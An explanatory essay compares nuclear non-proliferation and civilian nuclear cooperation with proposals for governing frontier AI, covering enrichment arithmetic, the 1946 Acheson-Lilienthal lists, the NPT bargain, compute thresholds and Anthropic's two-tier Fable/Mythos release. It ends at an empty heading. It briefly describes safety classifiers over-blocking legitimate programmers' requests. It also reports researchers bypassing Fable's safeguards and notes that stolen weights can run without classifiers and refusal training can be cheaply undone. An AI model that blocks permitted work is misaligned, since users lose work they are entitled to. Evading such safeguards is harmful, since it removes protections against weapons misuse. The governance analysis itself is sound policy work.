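# Nuclear non-proliferation and civilian nuclear safety cooperation as models for AI governance

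## How the nuclear field was divided and why AI is compared with it

Nuclear technology produces electricity, medical isotopes and bombs from the same few materials. In the quarter-century after 1945, governments came to trade in civilian reactors, fuel and training while trying to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more states (non-proliferation). Since 2023, company leaders, diplomats and scholars have proposed governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) on the same model. AI is also dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses, and some of its developers think it could do damage on a comparable scale.

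### Fission and the two routes to a bomb

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann showed in Berlin that a neutron can split the nucleus of a uranium atom. Each split, or fission, releases a great deal of energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If on average exactly one neutron from each fission causes another fission, the reaction runs at a steady rate and a power plant can use the heat. If more than one does, the reaction grows, and in a bomb it doubles dozens of times within about a millionth of a second.

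Few materials can sustain the chain reaction of a bomb. The main ones are highly enriched uranium and plutonium, which specialists call fissile material. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope needed for a uranium bomb. Almost all the rest is the heavier uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually by turning the uranium into a gas and spinning it through long chains of centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while bomb designers want about 90 per cent. However, enriching uranium to just 4 per cent takes roughly two-thirds of the separating work needed to reach bomb grade.

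The plutonium route starts inside a reactor, where uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium over several days. A chemical plant can then extract the plutonium from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing.

A country with a nuclear power programme trains many of the physicists, chemists and engineers that a bomb project would need. If it makes or recycles its own fuel, it also has the critical enrichment or reprocessing plant. Specialists use the term latency for the ability of a state without a weapon to build one quickly from civilian technology. Carl Robichaud, in the magazine *Asterisk* (2023), estimates that two dozen states keep some latency as a hedge, while nine have the bomb. Sources disagree about how sharp the line is between civilian and military uses. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) calls it a hard line, since a country can run reactors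 on imported fuel and never enrich to bomb grade or reprocess. That is true of reactors, but existing rules also let states enrich and reprocess for themselves, and Robichaud observes that a state can stay within those rules until it is very close to having a weapon.

### From secrecy to a divided field, 1946 to 1968

American physicists began restricting nuclear knowledge before their government took an interest. *Security Classification of Information*, Quist's history of US secrecy rules, describes how Leo Szilard and other émigré scientists pressed colleagues from February 1939 to hold back papers on fission. The effort failed at first, partly because the French group refused, but by 1940 the Americans were withholding important papers. One described how to make plutonium. Another reported that graphite would work very well in a reactor, where it slows the neutrons down. German scientists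 made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

After the war, Congress had to decide how much nuclear secrecy to keep. Senator McMahon's first draft of an atomic energy law, in December 1945, left basic science unrestricted and controlled only the related technical information. Legislators found that line hard to draw, and news of Soviet espionage in early 1946 increased support for strict controls. The Atomic Energy Act, which became law on 1 August 1946, restricted nearly all nuclear information. Its "Restricted Data" category covered atomic weapons, the production of fissile material and the use of that material for power. This information was "born classified", meaning it was secret from the moment it existed, even if a private citizen had produced it. According to Quist, Congress had concluded that weapons, power and science were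 largely inseparable, so the United States began by controlling civilian and military nuclear information together.

Abroad, the United States proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities in 1946, first in the Acheson-Lilienthal report and then in the Baruch Plan. Goldschmidt (1977), in *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, dates the failure of these first efforts to 1948. Secrecy also failed to prevent a Soviet bomb. In 1949 US intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union would most likely have one by mid-1953, and in 1950 at the earliest, but it tested one within months. In October 1951 Congress began to loosen the law with *Public Law 235* (1951), which allowed the United States to share certain Restricted Data with other nations, subject to a determination by the President.

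The larger change came on 8 December 1953, when US President Eisenhower gave his *Atoms for Peace* speech to the UN General Assembly (Eisenhower, 1953). He conceded that the American nuclear monopoly had ended several years before and that the knowledge would eventually reach other countries, "possibly all others". He proposed what became the International Atomic Energy Agency, now famous for its inspectors, as a fuel bank. Governments with uranium and fissile material would give the agency some of it, and the agency would guard the stock and allocate it to agriculture, medicine and above all electricity in places short of power. Eisenhower said one attraction was that this could begin before countries agreed on a worldwide system of inspection.

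Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in August 1954. According to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Acts*, some Democrats wanted only the government to run nuclear power plants, but Eisenhower signed a law that allowed private industry to take part. One section of the law, *Policy of Commission*, contains both halves of the later arrangement. Officials were to exchange no Restricted Data with other nations until effective international safeguards existed, apart from stated exceptions, but were to encourage the spread of scientific and technical information. Congress had adopted similar principles in 1946, according to the legal database Casemine. The 1954 law added commercial licences and provisions for cooperation with other nations, which gave the policy of encouragement some practical effect.

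The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed on 29 July 1957, after eighty-one nations unanimously approved its Statute in October 1956. It has both promoted and policed nuclear technology ever since. Its objective, as quoted in World Nuclear News' *IAEA celebrates 60th anniversary* (2017), is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its assistance for a military purpose.

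For a decade, the promotion of nuclear technology outpaced efforts to police its use. Many countries were planning or building enrichment and reprocessing plants, and Robichaud writes that Atoms for Peace and the wider nuclear trade sped up this work. From the 1950s, a dozen countries, including Sweden, Canada and Australia, seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons. In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. He was relying on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight states that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. Two of the eight, China and Israel, acquired them.

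Fear of that wave led the two superpowers to cooperate. Talks at Geneva began in earnest in 1965 and produced the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states, bars all other members from acquiring nuclear weapons, and calls for cooperation on civilian uses. The division between a shared civilian field and a closed military one was by then international law. Establishing it had taken 22 years and at least one complete reversal of American policy, so people who appeal to "the nuclear model" may mean quite different stages of this history.

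### Four activities that are easy to confuse

"Nuclear cooperation" can mean any of four activities. They have different participants and, more importantly for a comparison with AI, different disclosure practices. Everyday language can blur the distinctions between them, since the usual Russian and Chinese words, *bezopasnost* and *anquan*, each mean both safety and security.

| Activity | The danger | Who takes part | How much they disclose |
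|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety | Accidents in reactors or weapons | Plant operators, including through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO); national regulators; the IAEA, which sets standards; armed forces, for weapons | A good deal about civilian faults and near misses, though operators keep some reviews among themselves; very little about weapons |
| Nuclear security | Theft, sabotage or unauthorised use of material or weapons | Each state's own guards, police and armed forces, with IAEA advice on civilian sites | General methods; the details of guards, locks and weak points stay secret |
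| Safeguards | A state's diversion of civilian material to weapons | States that have promised not to build the bomb, and IAEA inspectors | Inventories and access to sites, given to the inspectors in confidence |
| Arms control | The growth or surprise use of existing arsenals | States that have the bomb, above all the United States and Russia | Counts and locations of missiles and bombers, given to the other side; warhead designs stay secret |

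How much is disclosed depends on who the opponent is. In safety there is no opponent, so an operator who describes a faulty valve helps every other operator and loses little beyond some embarrassment. In security the opponent is a thief, who would benefit from reading about a gap in the fence. Under safeguards the suspect is the government itself, so its own assurance is not enough and outsiders have to count the material. A site can do well in one of these areas and badly in another. A reactor may have an excellent accident record while its owner secretly removes plutonium, and a laboratory may account for every gram of its material but keep it behind a weak door.

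The IAEA works on the first three rows of the table and has little part in the fourth, arms control. A call for "an IAEA for AI" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which of the agency's jobs the new body would do. Arms control depends on agreements between the armed states, and these are in poor shape. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. A few practices fit more than one row. For example, the United States helped the Soviet Union, a military rival, with security by sharing the technology of permissive action links (PALs), coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon.

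### Who proposes a nuclear model for AI

A modern AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which the model repeatedly makes predictions or attempts tasks and software adjusts the weights to improve the results. Training requires computing power, or compute, which developers usually measure in operations and get from specialised chips in large data centres. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, though some authors reserve the term for models capable enough to threaten public safety. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. Some developers keep the weights secret, while others release open-weight models, which anyone may download.

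Klyman and Piliero, who are generally sceptical of the analogy, think it is strongest for the inputs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, an advanced model needs advanced chips, and few actors have much of either. In 2024 the United States and China held more than two-thirds of the world's compute. The analogy is weaker after training, because a model can be copied by transferring a file, while each additional bomb needs more fissile material. Once a developer releases a model openly, very little can stop its spread, and users can cheaply remove its guardrails with a little more training.

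The best-known proposal is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which the company's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for systems far more capable than human experts. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or compute, with powers to inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Tracking compute and energy use would help it find such projects. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then enact them. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. In the terms of the table above, the proposal combines safety regulation, security rules and safeguards-style inspection, but includes no arms control.

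Altman repeated the idea in Abu Dhabi that June, according to The Star's *OpenAI CEO suggests international agency like UN's nuclear watchdog could oversee AI* (2023), and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, also proposed an equivalent of the IAEA. Altman made the case again in New Delhi in February 2026, saying the world "may need something like an IAEA" to coordinate internationally, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). By July his emphasis had shifted. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes an article in which he proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. This resembles Eisenhower's 1953 offer more than an inspectorate, because it uses access to the technology as the inducement to follow the rules.

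Governments have taken up the comparison but disagree about what follows from it. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that at a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said the world must regulate AI "just as with the atom back then". The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any new global governance structure, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries to promote open-source models, which would spread the technology. Both the American and Chinese positions depart from the nuclear arrangement, which combined an international authority with limits on what could spread.

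Specialists are also cautious about the comparison. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by veterans of the atomic bomb project, gathered more than 60 people from the nuclear and AI fields. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), calls the analogy "informative and incomplete". Participants pointed out that governments built and controlled nuclear weapons from the start, while private companies lead AI for commercial reasons, and that the effects of a nuclear explosion are better understood than the risks of AI. They doubted that a body modelled on the IAEA would suit AI.

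### Hatz's review of the literature

The fullest survey of this debate is by Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, and added further works from their reference lists. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and had to draw explicitly on the nuclear domain for insight. Hatz left out works that mentioned the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, works with no recommendations for AI, and works that only argued for stretching existing treaties to cover AI weapons. Forty-three remained, which Hatz sorted into four problem areas:

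1. The early development of a transformative technology. These works study the years from the discovery of fission to the failure of international control, and they disagree about secrecy. Katja Grace finds that Szilard's campaign had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord, looking at Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, concludes that AI developers cannot put off safety work until just before they build a powerful system, since rivals would be close behind.
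2. International security and strategy. Most authors here decline to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. One model of such a race, by Stafford and colleagues, has the uncomfortable result that investment in safety can raise the overall risk, by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.
3. International institutions and agreements. The IAEA is a frequent model and a frequent target. Critics cite its trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software, the speed of AI development, the role of private companies, and the lack of any shared alarm like the one that followed Hiroshima. Many authors would combine features of several institutions.
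4. Domestic safety regulation. Authors borrow from the rules for nuclear power and other hazardous industries: developers would have to show that risks stay below a set threshold, carry liability for disasters, and report incidents. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic.

Hatz argues that much of what authors take from the nuclear case does not depend on close similarity between AI and nuclear technology. This central finding answers the usual objection that the two are too different for the comparison to be useful. Authors borrow concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that let them describe strategic rivalry precisely, including how AI rivalry differs. They also draw warnings, sometimes from the differences themselves, as when an author works out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Finally, the nuclear precedent makes them more willing to consider ambitious proposals,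 since serious officials in 1946 proposed handing the world's most dangerous technology to an international body.

This is persuasive as an account of how scholars use the analogy. It is weaker as evidence that the analogy leads to good policy, because the selection rules favoured authors who had already found something in the nuclear record to recommend, and because a concept can be useful even when the institution it came from would not work elsewhere. Hatz does not claim otherwise, and accepts that copying a nuclear policy directly would require a close similarity that looser uses of the analogy do not.

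## Drawing a line between safe and dangerous activities

To share one part of a technology and restrict another, governments need a rule for telling the two apart. A five-man board advising the US State Department made the first official attempt at such a rule for nuclear technology in early 1946. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the board sorted nuclear work into activities that countries and companies could safely carry out themselves and activities so dangerous that only an international authority should own them.

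### The 1946 lists

The board thought it could draw a line between safe and dangerous activities because uranium is the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can maintain a chain reaction. Thorium can help to make bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start with. Rich deposits of both occur only under special geological conditions, which limits the number of places a control system has to watch. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* contrasts this with a world in which people could get atomic energy from clay or iron, where protection would be "vastly more difficult". The board did not expect anyone to produce fusion reactions on earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States set off a fusion explosion in 1952. This part of the analysis has still lasted well, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to ignite it.

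*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called an activity dangerous if it solved, or could solve with subtle changes, any one of the main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning either into a weapon. This held even if the other steps were still missing. The dangerous list included mining and refining uranium, enriching it, running the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it, and research on atomic explosives. The safe list included radioactive tracers for medicine and science, small research reactors, and certain power reactors under light supervision. The report also treated research on applications as non-dangerous, and described research as the field with the greatest opportunities for national and private work.

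An activity counted as safe only if it physically could not contribute to a weapon, whatever its operators intended. For other activities, the board did not want to rely on good intentions or inspectors. It expected inspections of nationally owned plants to cause endless irritation and suspicion and to encourage deceit, and it called the chances of security "hopeless" if nations or their citizens did the dangerous work themselves. An international authority that mined and enriched uranium and ran reactors would also understand the technology well enough to notice when somebody else was misusing it. But the board did not want the authority to own everything, because a total monopoly would be hard to live under and would lose public support, and because the authority's experts would benefit from contact with outsiders.

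Power reactors were the hardest case. To class them as safe, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* relied on denaturing, which means mixing bomb material with another isotope of the same element. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate the isotopes because they are chemically identical, but the mixture still works as reactor fuel. The report estimated that a government that seized the denatured fuel from one large reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons, and that several of the steps would be conspicuous. It classed these reactors as safe but "more marginal" than the other safe activities. They also depended on dangerous plants, because only those plants could make their fuel. Each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require a dangerous one to generate about one kilowatt as well.

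Public discussion soon made too much of denaturing. On 9 April, less than two weeks after the report came out, the Department of State (1946) released a correction by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer. They wrote that no control system could rest on denaturing alone. Building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, but a government that already had such a plant would need only months. In some cases denaturing would merely make the bomb much weaker. Plutonium proved to be such a case. The US government disclosed in 1977 that it had in 1962 exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium.

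The board had expected such changes. It wrote that the line "will not stay fixed" and that a control agency would deserve confidence only if it was qualified to keep re-examining the line.

### How much of the work is civilian

Denatured uranium is what the industry now calls low-enriched uranium, and its distance from bomb material is easy to calculate. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, which count the effort of separation regardless of the machine that does it. An enrichment plant takes in *F* kilograms of feed and turns out *P* kilograms of product and *T* kilograms of tails, the depleted leftovers. If *x* is the fraction of uranium-235 in each stream, then:

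F = P × (x_product − x_tails) / (x_feed − x_tails), and T = F − P

Work = P × V(x_product) + T × V(x_tails) − F × V(x_feed)

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The function V is lowest for a half-and-half mixture and rises towards either pure isotope, so the formula gives the value the plant has added by separating the isotopes.

Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent uranium-235 from natural uranium (0.711 per cent) and leaves 0.3 per cent in the tails. It needs 0.897 / 0.00411, or about 218 kilograms of feed, and leaves about 217 kilograms of tails. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each value by its mass, then subtracting the feed term from the sum of the other two, gives about 193 separative work units.

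Now suppose the plant pauses at 4 per cent, the level of ordinary reactor fuel. One kilogram of bomb-grade uranium requires 24.2 kilograms of this fuel, and each kilogram of fuel takes 5.28 units to make. That is 128 units, or 66 per cent of the total. The same method gives the other levels:

| Share of uranium-235 | Uranium still to process | Work already done | Share of total work |
|---|---|---|---|
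| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 units | 0% |
| 4% (reactor fuel) | 24.2 kg | 128 units | 66% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 units | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188 units | 98% |
| 90% (bomb-grade) | 1 kg | 193 units | 100% |

Most of the enrichment work comes early because it consists mainly of removing uranium-238. The plant starts with 218 kilograms of uranium and has discarded nearly nine-tenths of it by the time enrichment reaches 4 per cent. At 20 per cent, the official boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, only a tenth of the work is left. Iran's enrichment to 60 per cent caused such alarm because almost no work remained to reach weapons-grade uranium.

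An enrichment plant of modest commercial size has far more capacity than a small weapons programme needs. A large power reactor uses about 20 tonnes of fuel a year, so a plant built to supply just one reactor must do a little over 100,000 units of enrichment work annually. If a bomb takes 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, that plant could in principle do the enrichment for one in about 17 days starting from natural uranium, or in about six days starting from reactor fuel. The operators would also have to rearrange the centrifuges, turn the product into metal and make the metal into a working weapon.

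### Latency and the case of Japan

These figures explain why a civilian fuel industry gives a state latency. Japan, the usual example, has belonged to the NPT since 1976. It has an enrichment plant at Rokkasho, where it also began building a large reprocessing plant in 1993. It owns more than 40 tonnes of plutonium separated from used fuel. Most of this is in Britain and France, which did the reprocessing, but eight to nine tonnes are in Japan. The IAEA assumes that about eight kilograms could be enough for a weapon, so the stock in Japan alone would be enough for roughly a thousand weapons.

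None of this breaks the treaty, and Japan accepts IAEA inspection of all of it. Yet the 1946 lists include both enrichment and plutonium extraction among the dangerous activities that no nation should carry out for itself. The board wanted to draw the line by activity, so that the dangerous plants would never be in national hands. The NPT draws it by purpose instead, so its members may own those plants while inspectors check that material stays in civilian use.

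A government's intentions can change faster than its nuclear facilities. Japan's nuclear program stays civilian because of the country's laws, public opinion, its alliance with the United States and the near certainty that inspectors would notice a diversion of material to weapons. Technical limits would not hold Japan back for long, though the delay is hard to estimate from outside because it also depends on warhead design, missiles and a political decision. Centrifuges do the same work in Japan and Iran, but other governments worry little about Japanese enrichment and a great deal about Iranian enrichment because they consider who owns a plant as well as what it can do.

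### Candidate lines for AI

Nuclear negotiators could at least agree on what they were measuring. An outsider can test a sample of uranium to find its enrichment before anyone has built a weapon. Researchers, companies and legislators have suggested several lines between safe and dangerous AI, but an outsider could measure few of them before anyone has built a dangerous system.

**Training compute** is the closest AI equivalent to uranium enrichment. It is a single number, and developers know roughly what it will be before training begins. Legislators already use it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts at 10^26. But developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability, whereas uranium enriched to 90 per cent is as dangerous now as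 it was in 1946. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called this "really bad news" for proposed agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure does not rule out that the very strongest Claude models used more. If they did, California's threshold would still cover those models but miss many that are only slightly less capable.

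OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. This avoids the efficiency problem, because loss measures the result of training rather than the effort put into it. But as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. So two models with the same loss could differ a good deal in what they can do.

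**Measured dangerous capabilities** are what a regulator would actually care about. Developers already test how much a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, and add protections when the results cross a threshold. It is hard to decide when that has happened. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes that Anthropic's marginal decisions are "ultimately a function of vibes", although he thinks most of them turn out well. In one exercise, 16 participants had 16 hours to work with Mythos 5.2 on a research scenario involving viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen thought they could not have finished in that time without the model, yet graders have never given a report in the series more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's higher biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted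 to know what score would have changed the answer.

The thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to two of the company's own thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. The 1946 board would have approved of the re-examination, but it wanted an international authority to do it, whereas Anthropic re-examines its own thresholds.

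A line based on **field of use** would allow AI for medicine or programming and bar it from weapons work. The 1946 board could do this for radioactive tracers because a tracer in a hospital cannot become a bomb. AI uses are harder to separate because safe and dangerous work often require the same knowledge. According to TechSpot, organisations with early access to an Anthropic model found more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems, and an attacker would want the same ability. In biology, Anthropic found that its line was too broad. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut its blocks on biology questions by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while continuing to bar virology and toxicology. A company can draw a line by field, but it has to judge each request separately and will often misjudge the intention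 behind it.

**Release of weights** is the easiest line to check, because a developer has either published the file or not. Caution also makes sense here, since publication is practically irreversible. But this line alone would classify a weak open-weight model as dangerous and a powerful secret one as safe. It would have to be combined with some measure of capability, and would then have that measure's problems too.

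**AI that automates AI research** somewhat resembles an enrichment plant, because its output can be used to make more of the critical ingredient. This line interests people who want to slow such research down and may be the most important of the five, but it is very hard to locate. Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying the question at Anthropic. According to Lorica's (2026) summary of the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to help from AI. But the estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models. The full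 range extends from a barely noticeable change to roughly three years' progress in one year.

Outsiders also have trouble seeing the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A few days later, Mowshowitz objected to the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research either.

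Better measurement may narrow this disagreement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute, how much of their research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic also promises in it to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. However, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

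### One model, two sets of safeguards

If no property of the technology clearly separates safe activities from dangerous ones, a developer can try to draw the line between users. Anthropic did this on 9 November 2026. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products that are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

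Fable and Mythos are interchangeable for most purposes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6 per cent for Fable and 75.3 per cent for Mythos on a test of scientific research, and attributes such gaps to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. For cybersecurity and protein design, the company lists only the Mythos scores. Anthropic vets Mythos users before giving them access and by default requires them to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, so it can also check on them afterwards.

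The line between safe and dangerous activities depends largely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the model from answering when a request looks harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets them to block many requests that are probably innocent so that they are more likely to catch the harmful ones. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5, the June predecessor of Fable 5.2, than for any earlier launch. As a result, the classifiers block some legitimate requests from ordinary programmers.

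This is similar to denaturing uranium, in that most users get the same material in a form unsuited to its worst uses. But a denaturant is mixed into the uranium, so a thief would still have to build a separation plant to remove it. A classifier runs alongside the model on the company's servers, and someone who stole the weights could run them without it. The stolen model would still be trained to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief could cheaply undo that training. The division between Fable and Mythos therefore lasts only as long as Anthropic keeps the weights secret, vets its customers competently and stays ahead of people looking for ways round the safeguards. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust against such workarounds.

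Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026, were also one model in two versions. Three days later the US government put export controls on both, after learning that researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic maintained that this had exposed no ability unique to the model. The order barred access by foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user of both versions.

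The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. The government had at first treated the two versions as a single technology, but then accepted the division between them in exchange for these promises. Similarly, a country may keep an enrichment plant as long as it behaves and others can check. Access can therefore be divided even when the technology can't, but someone has to keep enforcing the division. The seller mainly does this for Fable and Mythos, whereas an international inspectorate oversees a country's enrichment plant.

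### The general-purpose objection

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that the search for a nuclear-style line is mistaken because AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to the bomb. Nuclear fission has one overwhelmingly important strategic use and supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses in nearly every sector, most of them commercial. AI is not itself a weapon. It might help someone build one, but so might a physics doctorate, which governments do not regulate as they do weapons.

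They also describe the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. Advanced chips come closest in AI, since a handful of companies dominate their design and manufacture, but smugglers have moved them in large numbers, Chinese firms have strong reasons to catch up, and better algorithms can partly replace them. Their other argument is that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually. They would prefer specific standards for AI, drawn up by bodies like those that govern aviation, medicines and telecommunications.

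The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich observes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises have been disputes about where the line between harmful and beneficial uses was. Her observation answers the wider claim that nuclear technology came with a hard line and AI lacks one. She argues that such thresholds come out of political, legal and technical negotiation, and that states adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not always the most foolproof. Several founders of the nuclear order doubted that anyone could stop the bomb from spreading.

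The enrichment figures support her. Nothing physical changes abruptly at 20 per cent enrichment, and the 1946 board and the drafters of the NPT put the same plants on opposite sides of the line. Latency also weakens the claim that nuclear status is all or nothing, because a state like Japan gets some of the deterrent value of a bomb without having one. Horowitz and Kahn also allow for an exception to their own argument. A future superintelligence might give its builder a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like the binary case, though they consider this idea ambiguous and unproven.

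Röhrlich's reply is weaker against the argument about control. Governments could negotiate over enrichment levels because the material was scarce and they could withhold it from one another in the meantime. They also had an agreed scale, so two laboratories that test the same sample of uranium will report the same percentage, even if their governments disagree about what it means. In November 2026, METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, and in that case the measurement itself was in doubt.

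## Civilian access in exchange for giving up weapons

Under the NPT, most members agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for a claim on civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. Several authors have proposed a similar exchange for AI, with advanced chips or access to powerful models in place of reactors and fuel. How far the idea applies to AI depends on what each side received under the NPT and how much of it anyone could enforce.

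### What each side promised

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other country counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since. Five of the treaty's eleven articles contain most of the exchange.

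| Article | Who promises | What they promise | How others can hold them to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The five armed states | To hand nuclear weapons to nobody, and not to help any unarmed state get them | No inspections; mainly other states' intelligence services |
| II | All other members | Not to receive, make or acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them | IAEA inspectors check nuclear material |
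| III | Unarmed members; for exports, all members | To accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use; to export material and special equipment to unarmed states only under safeguards | Written agreements with deadlines; national export licences |
| IV | All members | To facilitate exchange of civilian equipment, materials and information | No quantities, prices or dates |
| VI | All members | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | No timetable and no inspectors |

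The promises of the unarmed states are the easiest to enforce. Each must negotiate a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and bring it into force within 18 months of starting talks. Article II also covers "other nuclear explosive devices", so a member cannot justify building a bomb by claiming it is for excavation. That was a realistic worry in 1968, when engineers in both superpowers hoped to use nuclear blasts for digging. Article V offered unarmed members the benefits of such explosions at a low charge.

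The Non-Proliferation Treaty's promises to states that forgo nuclear weapons are much looser than the commitments those states make. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and calls for the "fullest possible exchange" of technology, but an exporter that refuses to sell a particular plant can claim that no fuller exchange was possible. Article VI requires only negotiations on disarmament. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must conclude these negotiations as well as hold them. But when the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, sued over the lack of progress, the court dismissed the cases in 2016 on jurisdictional grounds.

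Many countries also received protection from the United States or the Soviet Union on the condition that they forgo nuclear weapons, an arrangement that appears nowhere in the five articles. Robichaud, in Asterisk, describes how the United States repeated its security guarantees to European and Asian allies that went without nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union suppressed the nuclear ambitions of its own allies. For a country like West Germany or South Korea, an American promise of defence probably mattered more than help with reactors. Describing the NPT as "reactors for restraint" therefore leaves out a large part of what these countries received.

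### The Baruch Plan and the problem of going first

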